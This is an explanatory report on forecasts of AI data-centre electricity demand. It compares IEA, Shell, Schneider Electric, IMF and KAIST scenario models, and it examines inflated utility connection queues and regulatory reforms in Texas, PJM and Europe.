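The agency's analysts expected electricity to cost more and data centres to keep growing. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), published in July, forecast that world electricity use would rise 3.6% that year, faster than in 2025, partly because of data centres. The analysts warned that expensive energy could still slow the world economy and reduce consumption. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) reports that they expected growth of close to 2% in the United States, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry. By November the agency had raised its data-centre projection for 2030.

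Higher electricity prices had so little effect because electricity costs little compared with the equipment it powers. One kilowatt of AI data centre capacity running at half load uses 4.4 megawatt-hours a year, which costs $350 at an illustrative price of $80 per megawatt-hour. If the price doubles, the owner pays another $350 a year on equipment that cost at least $40,000. A steel mill might close if its electricity price doubled, but the increase would matter very little to a company competing to build AI.

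The largest markets were also partly protected. The IEA expects American data centres to get about 60% of their electricity from natural gas by 2030, and Chinese ones to get about half from coal, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. The United States produces most of its own gas, and China most of its own coal. Europe is more exposed to imported gas, though the IEA expects renewables to supply nearly 70% of its data centres' electricity by then.

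A helium shortage was a more direct threat to AI construction. Chip factories use helium to cool equipment and keep it free of contamination, and they have no substitute for it in making the most advanced chips. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply before the fighting damaged its plants. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips, had been buying more than half of their helium from the Gulf. A long interruption would have reduced server shipments, the main input to the IEA's model, regardless of how much electricity was available. Manufacturers drew on their stocks and on contracts with other suppliers, and in November the IEA still named packaging, memory and power equipment as the bottlenecks.

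The fighting could also change where companies build. Attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones, and developers had almost 10 GW of projects planned in the Middle East, only a twelfth of the capacity the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. If chips are the binding constraint, cancelling those projects would mostly shift the chips to data centres elsewhere.

In the longer run, governments' response to the crisis may affect data centres more than the crisis itself. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) describes a new IEA case in which countries react by moving away from imported fuel more quickly. By 2035, energy-importing regions buy about 10% more electric cars and 50% more heat pumps than under stated policies. These would also need transformers and grid capacity, so data centres could wait longer for both.

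## Company scenarios and economic models of AI and energy

The IEA's projections are based on server counts and end in 2035. Shell, which helped make scenario planning famous in the 1970s, looks at the whole world economy up to 2100, and in 2025 it added a scenario in which AI drives growth. Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, had published its own AI scenarios two months earlier, and economists have since added AI to two large existing models. Most of this work is about AI's effect on the energy system, and much less of it is about whether the energy system will hold AI back.

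### Surge, Archipelagos and Horizon

Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) describes three futures. In Surge, governments worry about the security of AI hardware and data but give way because the economic benefits meet more urgent needs, according to Wood (2025), in *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, a set of Shell slides. The United States gains most at first, and countries without the necessary infrastructure, skills and market access fall further behind. AI enters the economic calculation through a simple identity:

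GDP = GDP per worker × number of workers

AI makes workers more productive but also displaces some of them. As an illustration, if AI raised output per worker by 10% and eliminated 3% of jobs, GDP would rise by 6.7% (1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067).

In Archipelagos, countries put their own security first. Trade disputes and border controls slow the spread of technology, including AI, and governments favour domestic fuels such as coal. Horizon works back from net-zero emissions in 2050. In this scenario, AI helps save energy and improve carbon capture, while climate policy determines which power plants can supply AI with electricity.

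| | Surge | Archipelagos | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on AI | Very little | Trade and security barriers | Climate policy, through the energy supply |
| World economy | About $400 trillion in 2060 | About $315 trillion in 2060 | Grows 2.5–3% a year in the 2020s, then just under 2% |
| Net-zero CO₂ | 2080 | First half of the 22nd century | 2050 |
| Warming in 2100 | 2°C | 2.5°C | Below 1.5°C |

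The two GDP figures come from Sustainability Magazine's *Shell's Energy Security Scenarios* (2026). In these figures, the economy in Surge is 27% larger than in Archipelagos, which amounts to only 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year over 34 years. Some of this extra growth comes from freer trade, because the scenarios differ in trade policy as well as AI. Shell's AI boom is therefore mild compared with AI 2027, in which a robot economy doubles in about a year.

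Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) mainly revised Archipelagos. Conflicts and trade tensions had worsened, so Shell assumed slower growth and less support for new low-carbon technology. Compared with the previous version, projected carbon dioxide emissions over the next two decades rose by about 10%, and projected warming in 2100 rose from 2.2°C to 2.5°C. Shell (2026) puts the Archipelagos economy about 8% below Horizon's in 2050. Surge kept its storyline and net-zero date, even though AI companies had greatly raised their spending plans in the meantime.

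In Shell's Surge scenario, data centres use 5,000 TWh of electricity in 2050, about 8% of world demand. Reaching that level from the 1,000 TWh that the IEA now projects for 2030 would require growth of 8.4% a year for two decades. At the 5% a year that the IEA expected for the early 2030s, data centres would use only about 2,650 TWh in 2050. Shell's figure is high, but it matches the top of the range in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, which applies five standard storylines from climate research to data centres and projects between 1,800 and 5,000 TWh in 2050.

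### Why power never runs short in Surge

In Surge, AI companies never run short of electricity. New energy infrastructure is built quickly, and where that isn't enough, owners keep existing plants running longer. Large technology companies build factories that make energy equipment in standard units, much as Tesla did with batteries. Small nuclear reactors mature in the 2040s and supply data centres first.

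Shell's own evidence suggests this is too smooth. Its 2025 report says new energy technologies have historically taken 15 to 25 years to become established and about as long again to spread through the energy system, while people adopt information technology about twice as fast. Shell concludes that AI will bring more disruption. A more direct conclusion is that a lack of power could hold back AI's growth for a decade or more. Keeping old coal plants open fills part of the gap in supply, but it doesn't help a data centre that lacks a power line or transformer.

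In Shell's Archipelagos scenario, political restrictions on sharing technology and data limit AI. Unlike AI 2027 and Europe 2031, Shell treats minerals as a serious constraint in all three of its scenarios. Copper demand in Horizon triples to 60 million tonnes a year by 2050, and a new mine can take 15 years to open. But minerals constrain the whole energy transition, and the published figures don't show how much a copper shortage would limit AI. These scenarios mostly treat energy as something AI consumes and helps to improve.

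A future with booming AI and high energy demand would suit Shell, which sells oil and gas. The company reports that the world needs continued investment in both "in all scenarios", currently about $600 billion a year, because output from existing fields declines two to three times as fast as demand might fall. The historian Jenny Andersson argues that Shell uses scenarios to show innovation and markets overcoming the world's limits. Her argument fits the Surge scenario better than it fits almost anything Shell published in the 1970s.

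The scenarios are more than advertising, since at least one includes a result that an oil company gains little from publishing. Carbon Brief's *Shell admits 1.5C climate goal means immediate end to fossil fuel growth* found that in the 2023 version of Horizon, then called Sky 2050, oil production never again exceeds its 2022 level. However, Shell says Horizon isn't necessarily plausible, and vouches for it less than for its other scenarios, which are better for its business.

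### Stocks, flows and delays

In Schneider Electric's study, *Artificial Intelligence and electricity* (Paccou and Wijnhoven, 2024), power shortages can slow AI down. The study uses system dynamics, a way to model things that accumulate and affect each other. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) describes the best-known use of system dynamics, the model of population, industry and resources behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*.

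A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the capacity of a region's grid. Flows add to it or reduce it:

capacity next year = capacity this year + new capacity − retired capacity

Feedback occurs when the size of a stock, such as the number of data centres, affects how fast it grows or shrinks. Data centres earn AI revenue that pays for more data centres, which reinforces growth. They also use up available power, which makes new sites harder to open and restrains growth. Delays matter most, because people keep reacting to a problem when its solution is already on the way.

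Suppose a grid can supply 10 GW to data centres, which use 6 GW and want 2 GW more each year. Planners order another 4 GW in any year when spare capacity is below 3 GW, and each order takes four years to arrive. Data centres reach the full 10 GW in year two and can't grow in years three and four, so the planners see no spare capacity and keep ordering. By year eight the grid can supply 26 GW and the data centres use 18 GW, which leaves 8 GW unused even though demand never weakened. A model that compares demand with a fixed limit on supply would show the shortage but not the later surplus.

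Paccou, who runs Schneider Electric's sustainability research, and Wijnhoven, of the University of Twente, built four scenarios. *AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (Devarakota, Tsesmetzis and colleagues, 2025) gives the electricity figures, which cover AI worldwide and start at about 100 TWh in 2025.

| Scenario | What happens | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable AI | Companies choose efficient models and sites | About 650 | 785 |
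| Limits to Growth | Shortages and regulation slow AI | 510 | 570 |
| Abundance Without Boundaries | AI spreads everywhere with little restraint | 880 | 1,370 |
| Energy Crisis | Demand outruns the grid and then collapses | 670 | 190 |

Efficiency saves electricity in Sustainable AI but increases consumption in Abundance Without Boundaries, where companies use AI everywhere because it is cheaper, which economists call a rebound effect. ITPro's *"Significant concerns" raised over impact of data center growth* lists the obstacles in Limits to Growth as power, data, minerals, computing resources and regulation. The list is unusually complete and includes training data, which the IEA's cases leave out. But because all the obstacles act together, we can't tell from the 510 TWh figure which matters most.

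Even the constrained scenario allows fast growth, with AI's electricity use rising fivefold in five years. The result is above the IEA's central projection of 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2030, although the definitions differ somewhat because ordinary data centres also run some AI.

Energy Crisis is the least plausible scenario. A fall from 670 to 190 TWh would idle at least 55 GW of data centres, which at the IEA's prices cost more than $2 trillion to build. Their owners would pay several times the normal price of electricity before switching them off, because power is a small part of their costs. For AI use to fall that far, governments would have to ration electricity and give data centres low priority. This could happen in one country after a bad blackout, but in the scenario it happens worldwide within five years.

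### The same names with different numbers

Schneider Electric later made American and European versions of its scenarios, and their figures are easy to confuse with the global ones. Schneider Electric's *The triangle that explains AI's energy problem* (2025) gives 127 TWh in 2030 for Limits to Growth, 261 TWh for Sustainable AI and 504 TWh for Abundance. These are evidently American figures, because Utility Dive reports 16.4, 33.8 and 65.3 GW for the same scenarios in the United States, and in each scenario the TWh figure corresponds to an average load of 88% of the GW figure.

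That load is well above the roughly 50% that the IEA's figures imply for data centres in general. AI sites may run at higher loads than others, but the difference changes the energy estimate by more than a third. The lowest scenario, Limits to Growth, is also already out of date. The United States probably had about 15 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2025, close to what that scenario allows for 2030.

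*AI & Energy in Europe* (Le Goff, Paccou and Wijnhoven, 2025) puts European AI's electricity use in 2030 at about 45 TWh in Limits to Growth and 145 TWh in Abundance. Subtracting the American and European figures from the global ones leaves 338 TWh for the rest of the world in Limits to Growth but only 231 TWh in Abundance. The rest of the world should use more in Abundance, so the global, American and European versions can't describe the same worlds. The slowdown also has different causes, infrastructure in the American version and mostly compliance rules and fragmented government in the European one.

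### Crossing demand with supply

The most useful part of Schneider Electric's work covers only Texas. Paccou and Wijnhoven (2025), in *Exploring AI electricity crisis scenarios*, combined three paths for AI demand with three for electricity supply (optimistic, realistic and conservative), which makes nine possible pairings. They then looked at the reserve margin, the amount by which available generating capacity exceeds peak demand:

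reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

Texas had an electricity reserve margin of 31.2% in 2025. In the Abundance scenario with conservative supply assumptions, the margin falls below the study's reliability threshold of 13.75% by 2030. In the Sustainable AI scenario, it stays above that threshold.

If capacity didn't change, a rise of only about 15% in peak demand would use up the difference (1.312 ÷ 1.1375 = 1.153). On a peak of 85 GW, roughly the state's record, that is 13 GW, which a handful of the largest planned AI campuses could add.

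The IEA's Lift-Off and Headwinds cases change demand and supply together. Combining each demand path with each supply path lets a planner hold demand at one level and see what slower construction does. A low reserve margin in the model probably means fewer data centres than the demand path assumes, not blackouts, because a grid operator who saw the margin shrinking would delay new connections first. Le Goff and his co-authors describe this happening in Germany, which has kept its grid adequate by holding back AI projects.

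Schneider Electric (2024) describes itself as a leader in energy management and automation, and it has a division for data centres. Its favourite scenario, Sustainable AI, calls for efficient cooling, smarter grids and flexible demand, all of which it sells. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the scenario. It doesn't make the Texas calculation wrong, and an equipment maker may well know more about transformer shortages than an economist does.

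### Matching scenarios by their mood

Devarakota and his colleagues at Shell tried to match Shell's scenarios with those of the IEA and Schneider Electric. They paired Shell's Surge with the IEA's Lift-Off and Schneider's Abundance, Archipelagos with Headwinds and Limits to Growth, and Horizon with High Efficiency and Sustainable AI. These matches seem reasonable, since the storylines are similar. The researchers paired the IEA's Base Case with Schneider's Energy Crisis because both were left over.

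The numbers in that last pair don't fit together, although each source is consistent by itself. The Base Case has all data centres using 945 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 TWh in 2035. If AI's use falls from 670 TWh to 190 TWh over those years, electricity use by ordinary computing must rise from 275 TWh to about 1,010 TWh. It would nearly quadruple during an energy crisis.

The researchers then averaged the scenarios into a central emissions path with a probability range around it, reasoning that reality probably lies in between. Shell dropped its three-scenario sets decades ago because managers kept making a similar assumption about the middle one. Four scenarios chosen for contrast aren't a sample of likely futures, so their average isn't especially likely to be right. The researchers also left Energy Crisis out of the range, partly because they had seen no such crisis in 20 years. Within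 a year, the war in the Middle East caused a severe energy shock. Data centres kept growing through it, so the researchers may still be right about the outcome, but 20 years without a crisis was a poor reason to leave the scenario out.

### What the IMF model does with a shortage

An economic model can show who has to use less electricity when it is scarce. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) uses IMF-ENV, the International Monetary Fund's computable general equilibrium model. The model divides the world into 25 regions and 36 industries that buy from one another, and finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. If AI companies buy more power, either generators produce more or other users consume less.

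The researchers took AI's growth from forecasts by McKinsey and JP Morgan, in which data-centre demand grows 22% a year in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China. They raised the productivity of the computing industry in their model until its electricity use matched the forecasts. They compared three scenarios: a baseline without an AI boom, a boom under current energy policies, and a boom with subsidies for renewables. They also reran the AI scenarios with two restrictions. One capped the growth of solar and wind at the average of the previous five years, and the other allowed no grid investment beyond the baseline.

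| Rise in electricity price by 2030, current policies | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 0.9% | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| Renewables and grid both restricted | 8.6% | 3.6% | 5.3% |

The unrestricted result depends on power companies responding very readily to higher prices. American electricity supply rises by 8%, or 525 TWh, for a price increase of less than 1%. That is hard to reconcile with five-year waits for turbines, and the restricted case looks closer to conditions in 2026.

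The grid restriction matters more than the other one. If the grid can't expand, electricity for AI has to come from other users, and energy-intensive manufacturing in the United States grows 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly. The AI industry can outbid other users because electricity is a small share of its costs. Bogmans and colleagues assume that this share is 4% for the American computing industry by 2030, so an 8.6% rise in the electricity price adds about 0.3% to the industry's costs. The same rise adds 2.6% to the costs of a factory that spends 30% of its budget on power.

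The IMF model improves on the company scenarios by showing how AI's demand for power affects other industries. When energy is tight, old plants run longer in Shell's scenario, and AI slows down or the grid fails in Schneider Electric's. In the IMF model, AI mostly gets its power, at the expense of other users such as aluminium smelters. The world economy still grows half a percentage point faster each year under current policies, so these losses are easy to miss in the total. Global greenhouse gas emissions rise by 1.7 billion tonnes between 2025 and 2030, or by 1.3 billion with renewable subsidies.

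The price estimate could be too low because the restricted case doesn't cap gas plants, although turbines have proved to be among the scarcest parts of the power system. It could also be too high because the model requires every new generator to connect to the grid. The researchers justified this requirement in 2025 by saying that off-grid power was a small share of the total. Developers have since planned many private gas plants for American data centres. If even a fraction of them are built, AI will compete less for the public grid and more for turbines and gas.

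### When efficiency wins

The IMF paper stops at 2030. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, go to 2050. The researchers, at the Korean university KAIST, added an AI industry to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which climate researchers use to study how energy, land use and emissions might develop together. Their central equation is:

E = S × γ

E is AI's electricity use, S is the amount of computation and γ is the energy used per operation, including cooling. The model calculates S from income and price. The baseline income elasticity is 2.5, so a 1% rise in income increases the use of AI by 2.5%.

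With γ fixed, American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Varying the price elasticity between −0.2 and −1.2 changes their electricity use by no more than 5% either way, so a tax on electricity would do little to restrain AI. Raising the income elasticity to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by about 150%.

Efficiency has an even bigger effect. Chips improve by about 180% per decade in the Slow case, while in the Rapid case performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, a 35-fold improvement from 2023. Electricity use in the Rapid case falls so low that the researchers call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test. They conclude that efficiency gains can hold total demand down for decades if they continue, but that demand growth dominates once they stop.

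The logic is sound, but the baseline makes efficiency look stronger than it is. With γ fixed, computation grows at the same rate as electricity use, so both only double between 2030 and 2050, growing about 3.5% a year. The world's AI compute has recently been roughly tripling each year. The Rapid case assumes that efficiency improves by 34% a year, close to the rate Epoch AI has measured in real chips. Efficiency gains therefore outweigh growth in use because the model combines a realistic rate of improvement with very slow growth in computation.

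If compute grew threefold a year with the same 34% efficiency gain, electricity use would grow about 2.2-fold a year (3 ÷ 1.34). Europe 2031 estimates that capacity is currently growing at about that rate. Nobody expects such growth to last until 2050, but the whole result depends on when compute starts growing more slowly than efficiency, and that date can't be estimated from elasticities borrowed from internet services and similar industries.

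The amount of computation is also far too small. The baseline γ is 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ exajoules per 10²⁴ FLOP, so 1.5 exajoules (420 TWh) buys:

1.5 ÷ (7.7 × 10⁻⁵) × 10²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That FLOP total is supposed to cover all American AI in 2030, but the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in January 2026 could already perform nearly ten times as much computation in a year at 40% utilisation. The researchers scaled γ to match observed electricity use, so their TWh totals for 2030 are reasonable, but their FLOP figures are not and aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. One likely cause is that some of the efficiency data comes from scientific supercomputers, which are rated using arithmetic that is more precise and takes more energy than AI needs.

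### What each approach can see

| Work | What it represents best | What scarce power does | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | How politics, trade and technology fit together | Keeps old plants open | A security issue, not a quantity |
| Paccou and Wijnhoven | Feedback and delay | Slows AI or causes a collapse | One obstacle among several |
| Bogmans and colleagues | Prices and competition between industries | Takes power from manufacturers | No separate limit |
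| Kim and colleagues | Income, efficiency and energy over decades | Raises prices, with little effect on AI | No separate limit |

Most of these studies are not local enough for a planner deciding on a power station. Annual totals also hide the hours of peak demand, which is why the reserve margin in the Texas study is useful. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) runs 21 AI scenarios through a model of the European power system and finds that planned generation and storage may fall short even in the lowest scenario, in which AI uses 73 TWh in 2050. This is partly because data centres raise peak demand, so the system needs more reserves as well as more energy. GCAM would not capture this effect, because Kim and colleagues left local grid limits for later work.

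The IMF paper's most serious weakness is that it sets no limit on chip supply. It projects that American data centres' electricity use will rise from 178 TWh in 2024 to 606 TWh in 2030. That increase of 428 TWh is nearly three-quarters of the increase the IEA expects for the entire world over the same period, and the IEA's figure allows for shortages of memory and packaging. Data centres can't use that much electricity if the chips aren't available, so the projected 8.6% price rise is probably too high for that reason alone.

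The omission also distorts the advice. In the IMF model, a bigger grid makes electricity cheaper and spares the manufacturers. A bigger grid would do the same in reality, but it wouldn't produce more AI in a year when memory factories are already running at full capacity. Modellers could include both limits. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, presents a system dynamics model, built for the Norwegian company DNV, that covers semiconductors as well as costs and infrastructure.

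## Electricity planners' forecasts of data-centre demand

Economists can estimate a country's electricity use from incomes and prices, but a utility deciding whether to build a power station or line needs a forecast for its own area, including demand in the busiest hour of the year. Utilities used to base these forecasts mostly on trends in population, industry and weather. Those trends don't help much with data centres, because a single new customer can add as much demand as a city within two or three years. Planners now start from developers' applications for grid connections, often give less weight to those at an early stage, and add the result to their forecast of ordinary demand.

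Developers had asked ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, for 445.8 GW by 2033. ERCOT (2026) reported in the spring how far these requests had got:

| Stage | GW |
|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 |
| Under review | 93.7 |
| Planning requirements met | 22 |
| Approved but not operating | 3.2 |
| Running | 5.9 |

ERCOT doesn't treat the whole queue as future demand, but new state rules required it to build its long-term forecast from figures that local grid companies supplied. In April 2026 it projected a peak of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. Texas's record at the time was 85.5 GW. Few people in the industry found the forecast credible. Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*, reports that even ERCOT considered its recent forecasts wrong, because so many developers had applied too early.

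In 2022, American utilities' forecasts added up to 24 GW of growth in peak demand over five years. By 2025 the total was 166 GW, about 90 GW of it from data centres, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). Independent analysts expected about 65 GW from data centres. Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’* says the utilities' figures imply that the new demand would run at 96% of its peak all year, which would leave almost no time for maintenance.

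### Why one data centre appears several times

A developer that wants one data centre has good reason to apply for power at several sites, because it will probably build wherever it can get power soonest and can't find out where that is without asking. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains that an application usually costs little, and that the developer signs a binding contract only after the utility has given it a price and a date. Until then, it can keep applications open in five states, for example, and drop four later.

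Different companies may also apply on behalf of the same project. Meta's former director of energy strategy said that technology companies receive the same proposal several times. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres under construction. Utilities can't easily spot the duplicates because they don't see each other's applications. Public-interest groups told federal regulators in 2025 that PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, had no way to check whether two of its member utilities were counting the same site.

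In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the physicist Amory Lovins (2025), a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, describes landowners who have no data centre planned but request power in the hope of selling their site to a technology company. He also notes that a developer may reserve enough power to train a model quickly, then need less once it is only running the model for users. A former Microsoft vice-president of energy estimated that only about 15 GW of the 80 to 90 GW of requests reported by American Electric Power, a large utility group, were likely to be real.

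Utilities have little incentive to doubt high demand forecasts. A utility that owns its power stations earns a regulated return on its investments, so a high forecast lets it justify building more and increase its profits. Regulators restrain it somewhat, because they can refuse to let it charge customers for wasteful investments. The bias is older than the AI boom. Lovins cites a review that found American utility forecasts from 2012 to 2023 were 23% too high on average.

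### Discounting a queue

Suppose a region's utilities have requests for 10 GW. Each project has applied in two regions on average, so half of the requests here will go elsewhere. Developers complete 60% of the remaining projects, and the finished sites draw half of their reserved power on average over the year. Hence:

10 GW ÷ 2 × 0.6 = 3 GW connected

3 GW × 0.5 = 1.5 GW on average, or about 13 TWh a year

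If the sites draw 80% of their reserved power in the busiest hour, the planner has to provide 2.4 GW, about a quarter of the queue.

The forecast peak depends heavily on guesses about how many applications developers file per project and what share of projects are completed. It is 4.3 GW with 1.5 applications per project and 80% completion, but 0.8 GW with four applications and 40% completion. A planner can also mistakenly discount for duplicates twice. If past records show that 30% of requests led to a data centre, that figure already excludes duplicate requests for projects built elsewhere, so halving the result to account for duplicates would remove real demand.

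Texas grid companies reported a total demand of 208 GW for 2030, based on contracts and letters from company officers. ERCOT's adjusted forecast was 138 GW. Ascend Analytics' *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth* estimates 120 GW, assuming delays and a 55.4% success rate for proposed projects. If existing customers account for about 85 GW of each total, new demand is 123 GW in the grid companies' figures, 53 GW in ERCOT's forecast and 35 GW in Ascend's estimate.

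### The 1999 forecast

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated in a *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", that the internet used 8% of American electricity and computing as a whole 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect that half the grid would power the digital economy within ten years.

Mills had written the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the arguments that followed. In it, Lovins calls the society a propaganda arm of the Western Fuels Association, a coal-industry body. The report's forecast covered two decades instead of one, so later accounts, including Lovins's, use the date 2020. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* mentions another version, 30% to 50% in two decades, and found no calculation to support the rise to half.

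Huber and Mills started their estimate of current use from a figure of 1,000 watts for a desktop computer and its accessories. The average user spent 12 hours a week online, which gives 624 kilowatt-hours a year. They rounded this up to about 1,000, reasoning that businesses probably used their machines more. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory measured a new computer and monitor at 135 watts.

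Within a month of the article's publication, two Berkeley researchers, with co-signatories from the electronics industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency, wrote to *Forbes* that it had also overstated the number of office computers by a factor of two. Berkeley Lab (2001) later estimated that all office and network equipment used 74 TWh a year, about 2% of American electricity, or 3% including telephone exchanges and the manufacture of chips and computers. Correcting Mills's assumptions reduced his estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight.

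Politicians from both parties and two major industry organisations repeated the claim anyway, and at least six investment banks based stock recommendations on it, according to *Network electricity use associated with wireless personal digital assistants* (Koomey, Chong and colleagues, 2003). People who cited it generally went on to recommend the kind of power infrastructure they already favoured. Lovins says that even US energy secretaries believed it.

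Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. That figure excludes home and office computers, but nothing suggests that all computing together used close to half. Power companies ordered more than 225 GW of new capacity between 1997 and 2003, most of which Lovins considers unnecessary, and demand took a decade or two to catch up. The computing forecast can explain only part of this overbuilding, since the orders began two years before the *Forbes* article. Deregulation had also drawn new companies into the power business.

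Huber and Mills's mistake is a good reason to check where a dramatic number comes from, but it is weaker evidence about AI. They were wrong about how much electricity computers were already using, which could be measured, while today's dispute is mostly about applications for future sites. Efficiency gains also held down demand last time. According to Lovins, the world's data centres increased their computing by 550% in the years up to 2018 while using only 6% more electricity. Efficiency has not kept up since then, and data centres' share of American electricity more than doubled between 2018 and 2023. Lovins wrote in May 2025 that AI's effect on national demand was scarcely visible, which was fair given the data he had, but the IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025.

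### Comparing the forecasts with chip supply

A data centre without chips uses very little power, so chip production limits how much of the forecast demand can appear. In July 2025 London Economics International, a consultancy, used this limit to test American forecasts in a study commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group.

The consultancy first added up the data-centre forecasts of utilities and grid operators covering 77% of the American power sector, using the low case where there was a choice. Forecast demand rose from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of 57 GW after rounding. The consultancy then estimated power use per AI chip, including its share of storage, networking and cooling, at about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 in 2030. Dividing the increase in demand by the power per chip gave an average requirement of 5.8 million new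 chips a year.

Finally, the study projected how many AI chips the world could make. Manufacturers shipped 3.85 million in 2023, and the study assumed average growth of 10.7% a year, which gives 7.9 million in 2030. The chips made from 2025 to 2030 could support 63 GW. The United States would therefore need about 90% of the world's output, although it accounted for slightly less than half of demand. If demand in the 23% of the power sector not counted grew at the same rate, American demand would be 74 GW, more than all the chips made in those years could use.

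The method is sound, but the growth rate is far too low. The study called its growth rates conservative because they were at the high end of industry forecasts. Those forecasts cover the whole semiconductor industry, including chips for phones and cars, and AI chips are taking a growing share of that industry's output. TSMC's packaging capacity, for example, roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and 2026. If AI chip production grew by 27% a year instead, with everything else in the calculation unchanged, the world's new chips would support 114 GW and the United States would need only half of them.

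Better supply figures make the test more useful. The IEA estimated the installed capacity of the world's data centres at 97 GW in 2024, including 42 GW in the United States. Its projection of 240 GW for 2030, an increase of 143 GW, already allows for chip shortages. The 90 GW in the utilities' 2025 forecasts would be 63% of that increase, and the analysts' 65 GW would be 45%, close to the United States' 43% share of capacity in 2024. This comparison is rough, partly because utilities forecast peak demand, which is lower than installed capacity. It suggests that the utilities' total is too high, though by much less than the consultancy thought.

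Comparison with a global forecast shows that the raw Texas forecast is too high. In the April figures, the state's peak demand rises by more than 190 GW by 2029, mostly because of data centres, while the IEA expects the entire world to add 120 GW by the end of 2030. But a state regulator needs to know which utility's forecast is wrong, and a national or global total can't show that.

### New rules in Texas

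Texas has gone furthest in changing what its forecasts count as demand. Under a rule that took effect in March 2026, forecasts after this year will include a large project only if its developer has signed a connection agreement, according to ERCOT.

For the 2026 forecast, ERCOT offered the state's Public Utility Commission two options. One scaled down the requests to match the share of past projects that had started up. The other counted only the most mature projects in Batch Zero, a new process for studying connection requests of 75 MW or more together instead of one at a time. In June the commission chose the second, so the 368 GW forecast was not used as the basis for planning.

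Batch Zero sorts projects into three groups. ERCOT's provisional results from September appear in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*:

| Group | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Base load, which gets all the power it requested | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load, which gets what the grid can supply | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded until a later batch | 373 | 302.2 |

Even the base load is more than half of what the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. Some of these projects will probably fail or use much less power than they have reserved.

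Governor Greg Abbott halted the process on 3 August and ordered an audit. ERCOT must now verify that each Batch Zero project is ready to build, for example by asking for permits and a lease or deed. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT has sent a survey of about 130 questions to 461 data centres. Meanwhile ERCOT stopped approving large data centres to start drawing power, and there was no public sign by late November that it had resumed. The audit's results are due on 10 December.

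ERCOT's audit of the queue has delayed other planning. ERCOT had already skipped its 2026 regional transmission plan to concentrate on Batch Zero. In its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), it warned that the audit would also delay the long-term forecast and the reliability assessment that depends on it. The Batch Zero study was due in April 2027, but ERCOT could not say whether it would meet that date.

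The commission's staff have also proposed a standard contract under which developers would pay the full cost of their connection and a minimum bill based on the power they reserved. ERCOT could give their capacity to someone else in certain circumstances. The contract should work better than asking developers how serious they are, because holding a place in the queue would be expensive.

### PJM and the federal orders

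The best evidence that such terms work comes from Ohio, in the PJM region. In July 2025 the state's regulator ordered stricter payment terms for data centres. S&P Global (2025) reports that by September, requests to American Electric Power's Ohio utility had fallen from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. A drop that large within a few months suggests that many applicants had no firm plan to build, although some real projects may have moved to states with easier terms.

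PJM is also changing how it forecasts. An outside review by Charles River Associates (2026) starts with an unconstrained estimate of data-centre demand, applies constraints, and then reconciles the result with the figures that local utilities submit. This order is sensible because double counting inflates the local submissions but not an estimate that starts from the whole market.

In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six grid operators, including PJM, to justify or revise their rules for connecting customers of 50 MW or more. Together they serve nearly two-thirds of the country's demand. Most of Texas is outside FERC's authority. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, describe what FERC wants from them:

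- studies that take 60 to 90 days
- financial commitments that increase as a project advances, to discourage speculation
- agreements that make large customers pay towards grid upgrades even if they use less power than they asked for
- service for customers who will cut their use when the grid is short

The energy lawyers Wilson and Li expect little immediate effect on data centres but shorter queues in the long run. Grid operators have made uneven progress so far. The operator in the central plains already had special rules for large customers, while New York's planned to file its first changes by December 2026.

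### Europe's full grids

In some parts of Europe, including Denmark and Finland, the IEA finds that planned data-centre capacity far exceeds what the grid can now support. A developer could easily apply for grid connections in both countries for the same project, so the excess doesn't show how much of the demand is real.

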